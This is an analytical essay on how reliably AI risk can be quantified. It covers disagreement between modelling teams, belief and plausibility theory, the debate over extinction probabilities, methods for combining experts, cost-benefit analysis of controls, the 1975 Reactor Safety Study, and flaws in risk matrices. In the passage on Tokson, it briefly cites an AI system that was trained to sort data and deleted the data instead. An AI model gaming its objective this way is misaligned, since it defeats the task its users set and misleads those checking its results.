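Gant, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion*, compared the predictions of 21 modelling teams with concentrations measured in ammonia field trials in the 1980s and 1990s. The predictions spread over as much as one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Teams using the same model usually made different predictions, so using a good model didn't guarantee an accurate one. But given appropriate inputs, most models matched the measurements well enough to meet the usual standards, and no type of model was better than the rest. Without the field trials,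 nobody could have distinguished the accurate predictions from the others.

### What agreement seems to depend on

The exercises measured different things in different ways, so the gaps below are only a rough comparison:

| What the teams estimated | Evidence they could use | Gap between teams |
|---|---|---|
| VaR (EBA) | Market prices every trading day | Upper quartile 1.3 times the lower |
| Losses from defaults and downgrades (EBA) | Rare events | Upper quartile 2.5 times the lower |
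| Pipe ruptures (Lauridsen and colleagues) | Industry failure records | Highest 6 to 44 times the lowest |
| Operators' failures (NRC) | Few records of the exact task | About 10 to 100 times, without the extremes |
| Loading arm failures (Lauridsen and colleagues) | Records for only some causes | Highest 620 to 14,000 times the lowest |

In general, teams agreed more when they had more outcomes to learn from. The comparison within the EBA's exercise is the most informative, because the estimates come from banks under the same regulator in the same year. A bank can check its daily VaR against about 250 trading days a year, and losses should exceed it on two or three of them. But the measure for defaults and downgrades is a loss expected once in 1,000 years.

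The rarity of that loss only partly explains why the banks' results differed. When the Basel Committee asked banks to recalculate it for their largest portfolio at the less extreme level used for VaR, the hypothetical results were not materially different. The banks' assumptions about how likely each borrower was to default and whether borrowers would default together mattered more. Both are hard to estimate from a small number of defaults. The EBA's separate exercise on loans similarly found variation in the default probabilities that banks estimate. Banks' real loan portfolios differ, and their past default rates explain some of this variation but not all of it.

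VaR in a period of market stress is a partial exception. It uses the same kind of daily prices as ordinary VaR, but the banks' estimates are about twice as dispersed. Each bank can choose which past crisis to use, and banks that use the same crisis agree more. Plentiful data therefore lead to agreement only if people also agree about which data are relevant.

Cyber risk has the same difficulty, despite its longer record of losses. Woods and Böhme reviewed empirical studies of cyber harm and found that neither typical nor extreme cyber losses are exceptional. But researchers still dispute whether data breaches are becoming more frequent. A company projecting next year's breach rate would have to take a side in that dispute, however well it knows its own systems.

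Some of the differences in the table have other explanations. Banks work under detailed common rules, and regulators question unusual answers, which pushes banks towards agreement. The pipe estimates are close together partly because the organisers had fixed the pipe lengths. The exercises can't show how much a complete list matters compared with outcome data, because no team worked from an incomplete list. But they do show that teams with the same complete list can disagree by a factor of thousands.

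### What the exercises imply for AI

The malware pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues was a small test of this kind for AI. Its two groups of experts differed by less than a factor of two on the four-hour exercise, far less than the ammonia teams did, but they estimated only one step of an attack. Both groups also started from the same figure of 25%, which pulled their estimates together, and a probability of 25% can at most quadruple.

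Suppose six teams estimated the incident rate for the company with 100 AI systems and disagreed as much as the ammonia teams did about a typical scenario after the recalculation. If their estimates centred on 1%, they would range from about 0.15% to 6.6%. The expected annual loss would then range from $300,000 to $13 million, even though every team listed the same 100 systems.

AI teams could do better or worse than that. The ammonia teams worked more than 20 years ago and had little chance to question the plant's staff. A company's analysts can talk to the people who use an AI system every day and can often test the system itself. But an update can change an agent's behaviour overnight, whereas a steel pipe's failure rate changes slowly. AI teams might also agree closely because they all rely on the same vendors' data, which would make their estimates more reproducible but not more accurate.

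A company could run its own test by giving several teams the invoice agent's complete inventory entry, permissions and payment log, and having each team estimate the annual loss independently. It would then settle any facts the teams had read differently, such as which payments count, and ask them to recalculate. The remaining gap between the estimates, which a better inventory entry could not reduce, would roughly indicate how much the figure depends on the choice of team.

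## Whether ignorance can be stated as a single probability

Suppose one face of a six-sided die has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives three answers to how likely a star is on the next roll. One face certainly has a star, so a person can be 1/6 confident that a star will come up. Four faces could have one, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. One of the three visible faces has a star, so a reasonable guess at the probability is 1/3.

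Someone can know how many faces a die has without knowing what is on half of them. Similarly, a company can have a complete inventory of AI systems that are too new to have a record of failures. Lohn thinks that this kind of ignorance outweighs randomness in estimates of AI catastrophe, and that a single probability hides it.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's alternative comes from a theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. Belief in a claim is the strength of the evidence for it. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it:

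plausibility = 1 − belief that the claim is false

Two faces of the die are certainly blank, so the belief that a star won't come up is 2/6 and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between the belief in an outcome and its plausibility is ignorance. When there is no gap, both equal the probability.

Lohn uses a murder trial to illustrate the difference from ordinary probability. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the jury has an 80% belief in his guilt but not a 20% belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness could still have named the right man.

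An expert's view of a catastrophe can therefore take the form of three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Lohn converts them to a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

p = C / (C + N)

Very different views can lead to the same probability:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
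| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the upper triplet knows everything relevant and thinks a catastrophe is fairly unlikely, while an expert with the lower triplet knows almost nothing. Both would report 25%, so a minister who hears only that number can't tell which expert gave it.

Lohn applies this to a study in which one group, the sceptics, put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and another, the concerned, put it at 25%. Both groups could have had the same belief of 0.05% and differed only over the evidence against extinction and how much they didn't know. But nobody asked them for triplets, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs did differ.

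The conversion to a probability is open to dispute. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes another rule, the pignistic probability, which divides the ignorance equally among the possible outcomes. This rule would raise the die's probability from 33% to 42%, and the lower triplet's from 25% to 49.9%. Lohn's rule also gives odd results when there is no evidence against a claim. It converts the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85], which represents slight evidence for a catastrophe and great ignorance, to a probability of 100%. Three numbers describe an expert's ignorance better than one, but a company that needs a single frequency for its loss calculation still has to choose a rule.

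### The argument against extinction probabilities

Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities and to ask about certainty as well. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should stop relying on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work, or to companies using them. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability only from past events, a theory, or judgement. They reject all three as grounds for a probability of extinction.

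#### Past events

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Insurers have to decide which drivers count as similar, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that different choices might change the estimate by only about 20%. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to estimate how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

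In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Tokson replies that the parts of the scenario have precedents even if the whole doesn't. AI already outperforms people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data instead. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson proposes estimating the probability of each part from such precedents and multiplying the results.

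These precedents make each step easier to take seriously, but they don't provide a rate. To calculate a rate from the sorting program, someone would have to decide how many well-behaved programs to count alongside it. Errors in the separate estimates can also compound when the estimates are multiplied, as in Carlsmith's model.

*Not Even Wrong*, the Cosmos Institute's essay against extinction probabilities, adds the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that anyone who judges a one-off event must decide what kind of event it is, and that the probability depends on that choice. He applies this even to personal degrees of belief, which some people say need no reference class.

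If Hájek is right, though, the problem also applies to risks other than extinction. The manufacturer could compare its invoice agent with clerks or with ordinary payment software. Suppose clerks make a costly mistake in one payment out of 10,000 and the software in one out of a million. At 50,000 payments a year, the first comparison implies five such mistakes a year and the second implies one every 20 years. Even a perfect inventory entry doesn't show which comparison is better. The agent's own record soon will, at least for common mistakes, but no record could do this for extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call this a difference of degree.

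#### Theory

A good theory can make up for a lack of past events. No asteroid impact has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how impact frequency falls with size, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the outcome depends on technological progress and governance. Some researchers assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a brain. Even if they are right, nobody could use that assumption to work out whether people could control the AI.

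Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, objects that governments have to divide their resources between asteroids, climate change and AI whether or not there is a good theory of each risk. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, Hickman (2024) considers a solid estimate of a tiny risk less useful than a range of speculative estimates of a larger one. This argument assumes that the risk from AI is larger, which is part of what the estimates are supposed to establish.

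*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Alexander, 2024) argues more generally that even people with formal models need informal judgement, because several models usually fit a problem and somebody has to decide how far to trust each one. That is true, but judgement plays a small part in an estimate of asteroid risk and supplies nearly all of an estimate of AI risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that to decide whether a policy is worthwhile, a government needs to know the risk without it. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them. Two forecasters who agree about the technology could therefore give different probabilities because they expect different amounts of safety work.

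#### Judgement

That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

They argue that a good track record wouldn't show whose number to trust, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise people for exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other never goes below 1%. If the forecasters answer separate sets of questions with true probabilities anywhere from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the honest one is better.

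The number is so high partly because of the test's design. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would do, since the cautious forecaster would expect ten events and only about five would happen. Organisers who ask about many unlikely events can therefore catch people who exaggerate small risks, but would still have to assume that skill at judging those events carries over to extinction.

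Hickman's main reply, which Jones also gives to critics of FAIR, is that people who reject numbers make estimates anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, favour policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", and think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

One of Hickman's own examples inadvertently shows how numbers can expose an inconsistency. A sceptic gives extinction from AI a one in a million chance, and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. Hickman suggests that the sceptic might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. But a 1% chance of facing a one in a thousand risk already implies a risk of one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original estimate. To be consistent with that estimate, the sceptic could go no higher than one in 10,000 after the attack.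 Nobody could have found this inconsistency if the sceptic had only moved from "negligible" to "very unlikely".

Hickman also values changes in a forecast. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. On 11 February 2022 they put it at 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. But this is only one success, on a question that was soon resolved.

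Tokson objects more to the conclusion than to the criticism of the numbers. Governments have acted on climate change and pandemics without exact probabilities. When a technology carries more than a trivial risk of catastrophe, Tokson would have them choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone still has to judge whether the risk is more than trivial. Another reader pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

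### Why a decision might require one number

Alexander denies that a probability has to convey how much the speaker knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a biased coin for someone who doesn't know which way it's biased. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and a listener can ask how much evidence is behind it. On this view, somebody who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world would have to say 50%. People find that absurd because they do know something, such as that most technologies haven't destroyed the world.

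However, "50%" follows from ignorance only if there are two possibilities. Dividing the probability equally gives a 1/2 chance of a star if a hidden face of the die is either starred or blank, but 1/3 if it could also have a circle. Fox and Clemen found that experts' estimates depend on the choice of categories in the same way, and here there is no evidence to correct for it.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, defends single numbers with a pair of bets. Applied to the invoice agent, they might be:

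| | Agent pays a forged invoice this year | Agent doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

Someone announces both bets in advance, then offers them one after the other. A person with a single probability takes A if that probability is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, and so always takes at least one. A person whose probability is a range from 10% to 80% might find neither bet clearly attractive and refuse both, giving up a certain $5. Elga considers this irrational. The person could avoid it by always betting as if the probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but then having a range instead of a single probability would make no difference to any choice.

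Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way is to consider the two bets together and plan to take both. Even if Elga is right that a rational person needs a single number, his argument doesn't determine which one, since settling on either 10% or 45% would keep someone from rejecting both bets.

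A single probability also doesn't show whether to find out more before deciding. Suppose a ticket costs $20 and pays $60 if the die comes up with a star. At a probability of 1/3, the price is fair. If all the die's faces are visible and two have stars, the buyer gains nothing by inspecting it. With Lohn's die, the buyer could look at the hidden faces and skip the ticket if there are too few stars. If each hidden face has an independent one in three chance of a star, that look is worth about $3. The manufacturer has the same reason to test a new agent before giving it access to the bank account, even if the best guess at its failure rate is the same as for a well-understood system.

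Bayesians can calculate the value of looking, but 1/3 alone isn't enough. They need a probability for each possible number of stars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls Bayesian methods the natural framework for AI risk because analysts can start with expert judgement and update it as they test new models. These methods don't require analysts to report only one number. For high-stakes decisions, the paper recommends presenting a family of risk curves, which show both the probability of each level of harm and the analysts' confidence in that probability.

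### Ranges of probability

Elga argues against using ranges of probabilities, but he gives a good example of why people want them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to see how anyone, however intelligent, could use this evidence to work out an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) presents ranges as a way to separate how much evidence there is from which way it points. It describes Daniel Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second that blue is more likely than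 red, so no single set of probabilities fits both. Someone who gives blue a probability range from 0 to 2/3 can explain both choices as a preference for known odds.

The fact that people choose this way doesn't prove that they should. They may suspect that whoever offers the bet has filled the urn to their disadvantage, and someone who uses ordinary probabilities could sensibly worry about that too. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than is usually thought.

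In the fuller version of the theory, a person's opinion is like a committee whose members each have exact probabilities and update them by Bayes' theorem when evidence arrives. This works well if the members start fairly close together. But if the committee includes every possible opinion, some members will always hold their starting probabilities too firmly for the evidence to change them much, and the range will never narrow. Using a range therefore also requires a judgement about which opinions to exclude at the start.

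For catastrophes, an honest range may be too wide to use. The expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give a range of 0.1% to 99.7%. Lohn thinks that large plausibility figures might motivate more aggressive policy, but a plausibility of 99.7% means only that there is little evidence against the catastrophe. A poorly understood danger would get a high figure whether or not it was real. In the extreme case for which Kutej and Rass reserve the word "ignorance", even giving a range assumes too much. Catastrophe scenarios may come close to that case, since Jackson and colleagues point out that people dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers.

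A regulator with a range of probabilities may still have to pick one. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that picking the top of the range is the cautious choice, while picking the bottom avoids unnecessary rules. More evidence about the AI system can narrow the range, but it can't determine how cautious the regulator should be.

### Combining sources that conflict

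Companies and governments usually consult several experts, and methods for combining beliefs can give surprising results. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The combined figure depends on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | either | 32% | 100% |
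| There will be no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| There will be no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules multiply the experts' numbers. In the lower two rows, the experts agree on a catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up the rest, so belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance.

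The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh devised a well-known counterexample to Dempster's rule. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis on which they agree, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards everything else, which makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

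*Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) argues for replacing the theory because such results could make an AI system overconfident when its sensors disagree. Yet multiplying the doctors' ordinary probabilities gives the same answer. The problem is treating each doctor as certain that the other's diagnosis is impossible. If the analyst treats both as only 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion 47% each and the tumour 1%. Anyone who combines experts this way should allow for an expert being wrong, though the 90% is itself a judgement.

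Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, so for experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. Lohn calls the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results an important shortcoming, and acknowledges that experts have had more practice estimating probabilities than beliefs.

### Reporting the strength of knowledge

Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, makes the simpler proposal of keeping the probability and reporting beside it whether the knowledge behind it is strong, moderate or weak. Signs of weak knowledge include crude assumptions, scarce or unreliable data, and disagreement among experts. The rating measures this knowledge rather than the analysts' skill, so a careful estimate based on little data can be rated weak and still be better than a careless one based on plenty.

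Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, apply the idea to AI that screens job applicants. They first looked at how researchers report these fairness tests and found that 21 of 28 sets of results gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

They then reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified candidates whose names suggested that they were Black or white men. For each job, they compared the rates at which the two groups reached the top 50. By a common rule of thumb, the result is discriminatory if the lower rate is less than 80% of the higher one. Another threshold, from a test of statistical significance, is about 67%:

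| Threshold | Share of cases that count as discriminatory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55.4% | 54.1% to 56.7% |
| 67% | 20.7% | 19.7% to 21.8% |

With so much data, chance variation is small. The choice of threshold changes the estimate far more, so Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting that the probability of harm is between 19.67% and 56.70%. They rate the knowledge behind this range as weak, partly because the experiment left out human reviewers and simplified how résumés differ. A proposed "AI Risk Report Card" puts severity, chance variation and strength of knowledge on one page, but nobody has yet tested whether it helps people make decisions.

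The two thresholds measure different things, so most of the range's width comes from an unsettled definition, much like the unspecified pipe lengths in the ammonia exercise. The range also doesn't account for the simplifications that made the knowledge weak. If human reviewers correct most of the model's rankings, the real rate of harm could be below 19.67%.

Strength ratings also have limits. As with any verbal scale, two assessors may disagree about whether knowledge is weak or moderate. If the company with 100 AI systems reports an expected annual loss of $2 million with "weak knowledge", its board learns that the true figure could be very different, but not whether it is higher or lower, or by how much. The board can best use the label to decide which estimates to investigate before relying on them.

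Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, argues that AI governance should rely much less on numbers and measure risk through discussion among the people it affects, because quantification creates false certainty and many of the hardest questions, such as what counts as fair, are about values. The hiring experiment supports part of this, since no measurement can decide whether 80% or 67% is the right threshold. But once people have chosen a threshold, they have good reason to want a measured figure, because "some discrimination" would describe both 20.7% and 55.4%.

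## Which decisions a doubtful figure can support

A risk figure can be wrong by a factor of ten and still lead a company to the right decision, as long as the correct figure would have led to the same one. How reliable a figure has to be therefore depends on its use:

| Use | What has to be right |
|---|---|
| Exposing assumptions to review | Reviewers must be able to inspect the calculation, but the total can be wrong |
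| Ranking risks | The errors must be smaller than the gaps between risks, or affect all the risks alike |
| Choosing between controls | Each control's savings compared with its cost |
| Pricing insurance | The average loss across all policies, and how much of it could arrive at once |
| Declaring a risk acceptable | The actual size of the risk, including rare disasters and scenarios nobody listed |

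### A control that costs $300,000

Suppose the company with 100 AI systems can buy a control for $300,000 a year, such as software that blocks suspicious actions by agents, and expects it to halve losses. The control pays for itself if the expected annual loss without it is more than $600,000, because half of that is the control's price.

If analysts put the expected loss between $1 million and $20 million, the company should buy the control. The range is wide, but the control saves $500,000 a year even at the bottom of it. No value in the range would change the decision, so paying for a better estimate would be a waste. A range of $0.2 million to $20 million is only $0.8 million wider, but it includes values on both sides of the break-even point, so the company can't decide from that range alone.

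In that case the company can compare the two possible mistakes. If the expected loss is $200,000, buying the control wastes $200,000 a year. If it is $20 million, not buying the control costs the company $9.7 million a year. If these were the only two possibilities, the control would be worth buying as long as the higher one had at least a 2% chance of being right. The company may find that easier to judge than the loss itself. But the required chance falls as the higher figure rises, so a vendor who talks the company into raising the top of the range to $200 million lowers it to 0.2% without providing any evidence.

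The control's effect is often a judgement too. If it prevents only 10% of losses, the break-even point rises to $3 million, which falls inside the range of $1 million to $20 million, so the range no longer shows whether the control is worth its cost. At the bottom of that range, the control has to prevent at least 30% of losses to pay for itself, and some well-known controls may not. In the cyber insurance data, companies without multi-factor login were 1.4 times as likely to have an incident. Even if the missing login check caused the whole difference, adding it would prevent only about 29% of their incidents.

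The company's own estimate of $2 million is well above the break-even point. If the true incident rate is within a factor of three of 1%, the expected loss is at least $670,000 and the control is still worth buying. If six teams disagreed as much as the ammonia teams did, the lowest estimate would be $300,000, and the team that made it would advise against buying. A $100,000 control with the same effect would break even at $200,000, and all six teams would recommend it.

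When two controls reduce the same losses, the choice between them may not depend on how large those losses are. A control that prevents half of them is better than one that prevents 30% for the same price, whether the total is $1 million or $20 million. Controls against different risks are harder to compare. An expert who overestimates every AI risk threefold would spend too much on AI and too little on fire safety.

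Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that qualitative ratings don't allow a rational comparison of this kind and usually ignore the dependence between failures. Like Kaplan and Garrick, she doesn't think the expected loss is enough to base a decision on. If a $200 million loss would bankrupt a company, it might sensibly pay for a control that costs more than it saves on average.

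### The Reactor Safety Study

The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) produced an estimate of total risk that its sponsor later disowned, but its ranking of risks proved valuable.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972. Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that a 1957 government report had estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, and the commission wanted to show how unlikely such an accident was. Earlier probability estimates had varied wildly. One contractor could say only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. The manufacturer General Electric estimated a chance of about one in 400 trillion that a reactor would fail to shut down when it should, while experts in three countries estimated between one in 100 and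 one in 10,000.

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people. They drew event trees, which start from one failure, such as a broken pipe, and follow what happens if each safety system works or fails. They used fault trees and records of pumps, valves and human errors to estimate how often each safety system would fail. They then calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population.

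The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Among 100 reactors, an accident that killed at least 1,000 people would happen about once in a million years, and the executive summary gave the same odds for a meteor killing that many Americans. The stated uncertainty was a factor of five either way for probabilities and a factor of four for the number of deaths.

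Operating experience could not have confirmed these numbers. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, which by the usual statistical standard was compatible with a rate as high as one melt per 67 reactor-years. The summary said that the study did not judge whether the risk was acceptable, but the press release called the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks", and readers concluded that it was acceptable.

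After congressional critics pressed for a review, the commission appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. But they could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and they were certain that the error ranges were too narrow. They blamed poor data, faulty statistics and inadequate treatment of common-cause failures. They also said that nobody can prove a fault tree complete, so analysts have to show that whatever they omitted contributes little.

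In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. In the statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commission no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. The accompanying instructions to staff separated the uses of the study's numbers:

| Use | Instruction |
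|---|---|
| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Allowed, if staff consider the panel's criticisms |
| Estimating the relative importance of accidents | Allowed where the accidents are similar enough to compare despite poor data |
| Estimating how often a subsystem fails | Only with adequate data, and with uncertainties quantified or a cautious analysis |
| Comparing nuclear power with other dangers | Only with a statement of how uncertain the estimates are |
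| Serving as the main basis for a regulatory decision | Forbidden |

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. The accident involved a small leak and mistakes by operators. Rasmussen's team had identified both as major contributors to the risk, while regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. Lewis and colleagues had complained months earlier that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this finding. The commission had thus publicised the total, the weakest part of the study, and made little use of the ranking. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, investigators of the accident called for greater use of risk assessment, and the method slowly returned.

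The accident doesn't show that the total was right. The study estimated the chance of a core melt among 100 reactors at one in 200 per year, or about 2% in the four years after publication. One accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low, but it doesn't show by how much. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which defends the study on behalf of the electric utilities' research institute, argues instead that the study's results were most likely too pessimistic, and at most four times too optimistic. On most other issues, the institute's reviews of the study agreed with Lewis's panel.

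The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement instead of deciding by either alone. A company could use an AI risk model in the same limited way. If a model of the manufacturer's invoice agent shows that most of the loss comes from many small payments below the approval limit rather than a few large forgeries, the company knows where to add checks even if the total is wrong. But in the simulator study of nuclear operators, analysts often ranked tasks wrongly when success depended on people's decisions.

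### Whether coloured grids are safer

A company that distrusts risk estimates in money may use a coloured risk matrix instead, as two groups did for the hydrogen station. Cox (2008) analysed these grids mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical one can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks (for example, less than 10%). Many pairs get the same colour, and others can be ranked in the wrong order.

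A grid with three equal bands on each side shows how. Suppose likelihood runs from 0 to 100% a year and losses run from zero to $3 million. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the rest are yellow:

| Risk | Chance per year | Loss | Expected annual loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $1.1 million | $385,000 | Yellow |
| B | 30% | $2.9 million | $870,000 | Green |

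Risk B is more than twice as large but gets the safer colour, because its likelihood is just inside the lowest band.

Choosing different colours would not solve the problem. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three conditions that Cox thinks a matrix should meet. Every red risk should be larger than every green one. A risk that gradually becomes more likely and more severe shouldn't jump straight from green to red. Cells with equally large risks should have the same colour, at least for red and green.

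These conditions allow only the colouring above for a three-by-three grid with three colours. Risks of equal size lie on a curve, because a higher likelihood offsets a lower loss, but the edges of cells are straight. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, a curve of equal risk would cross that edge. Some points in the green cell would then be above the curve and some in the red cell below it, so a green risk could be larger than a red one.

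This result makes catastrophes awkward to rate. The whole bottom row has to be green, because even the cell with the largest losses includes risks that almost never happen. In the example, a 30% chance of the worst loss on the scale is rated green.

Risk matrices do worst when frequent events are small and rare events are large, which is common. In a two-by-two grid with likelihood up to 100% and losses up to $1 million, each split at the midpoint, a risk is "low" if it falls in the lower half of both scales and "medium" if it falls in the upper half of only one. A 60% chance of losing $150,000 is medium, with an expected loss of $90,000. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is low, with an expected loss of $140,000. If losses fall by $10,000 with each extra percentage point of likelihood across all the risks, every low risk has an expected loss at least as large as every medium one, so the matrix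 ranks them worse than a coin toss would.

One reply from defenders of matrices is to use logarithmic scales, as Levine (2012) recommends in *Improving risk matrices*. Each band might be ten times the one before, which distinguishes better between risks of very different sizes. With tenfold bands, a company can number the bands in order and add each risk's likelihood and severity numbers. If one risk's sum is at least two higher than another's, its expected loss is never smaller, but sums that differ by one can still rank two risks in the wrong order.

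Others object that Cox tested the grid, not how people use it. The risk consultant Julian Talbot points out that the paper's only table of consequences is a poor example of how practitioners define them. Glen Alleman, replying to the blog post, describes crewed spaceflight programmes that define all five levels on each axis in engineering terms and have a board review each risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends matrices as a quick way to direct senior managers' attention to the most significant risks, a task that needs less accuracy than dividing up a budget.

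These replies show that a matrix can be a reasonable first filter. But a Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) paper found no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, according to SPE's summary. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 2,699 people understood matrices modelled on Britain's national risk register, in which each likelihood band is five times the last. The matrices were not always better than a short paragraph of text. People understood them better when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because labels of 1 to 5 hide how quickly the risk grows.

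The colours in a risk matrix also cause bias. Researchers at Cambridge University's Winton Centre found that people preferred to spend money on moving a risk into a cell of a different colour, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do this. A risk manager might therefore fund a small improvement that turns a red risk yellow instead of a larger one that leaves it red.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing matrices with quantitative ranges. That would remove the errors Cox identified, which happen even when the assessor knows the exact likelihood and loss, but it wouldn't improve the inputs. If an expert can't tell whether a likelihood is 1% or 10%, a matrix that puts both in one band at least doesn't imply that the expert can. The FAIR Institute's *The Risk of Mis-Quantifying Risk* accepts numbered ratings for sorting risks quickly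 but warns against doing arithmetic with them, since nobody knows whether a 2 is twice as bad as a 1.

### What Europe asks of AI developers

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk. A systemic risk is one that could harm society on a large scale, such as help with building biological weapons. As the Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the process, developers first model how a scenario could unfold, use that to choose tests, and then use the results in their estimate.

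AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirement to estimate risk a major advance over current practice, but notes that developers may give the estimate in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form. The code's examples include a rating of "moderate" and a matrix entry that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A developer can therefore comply by using a risk matrix, the format that Cox criticised.

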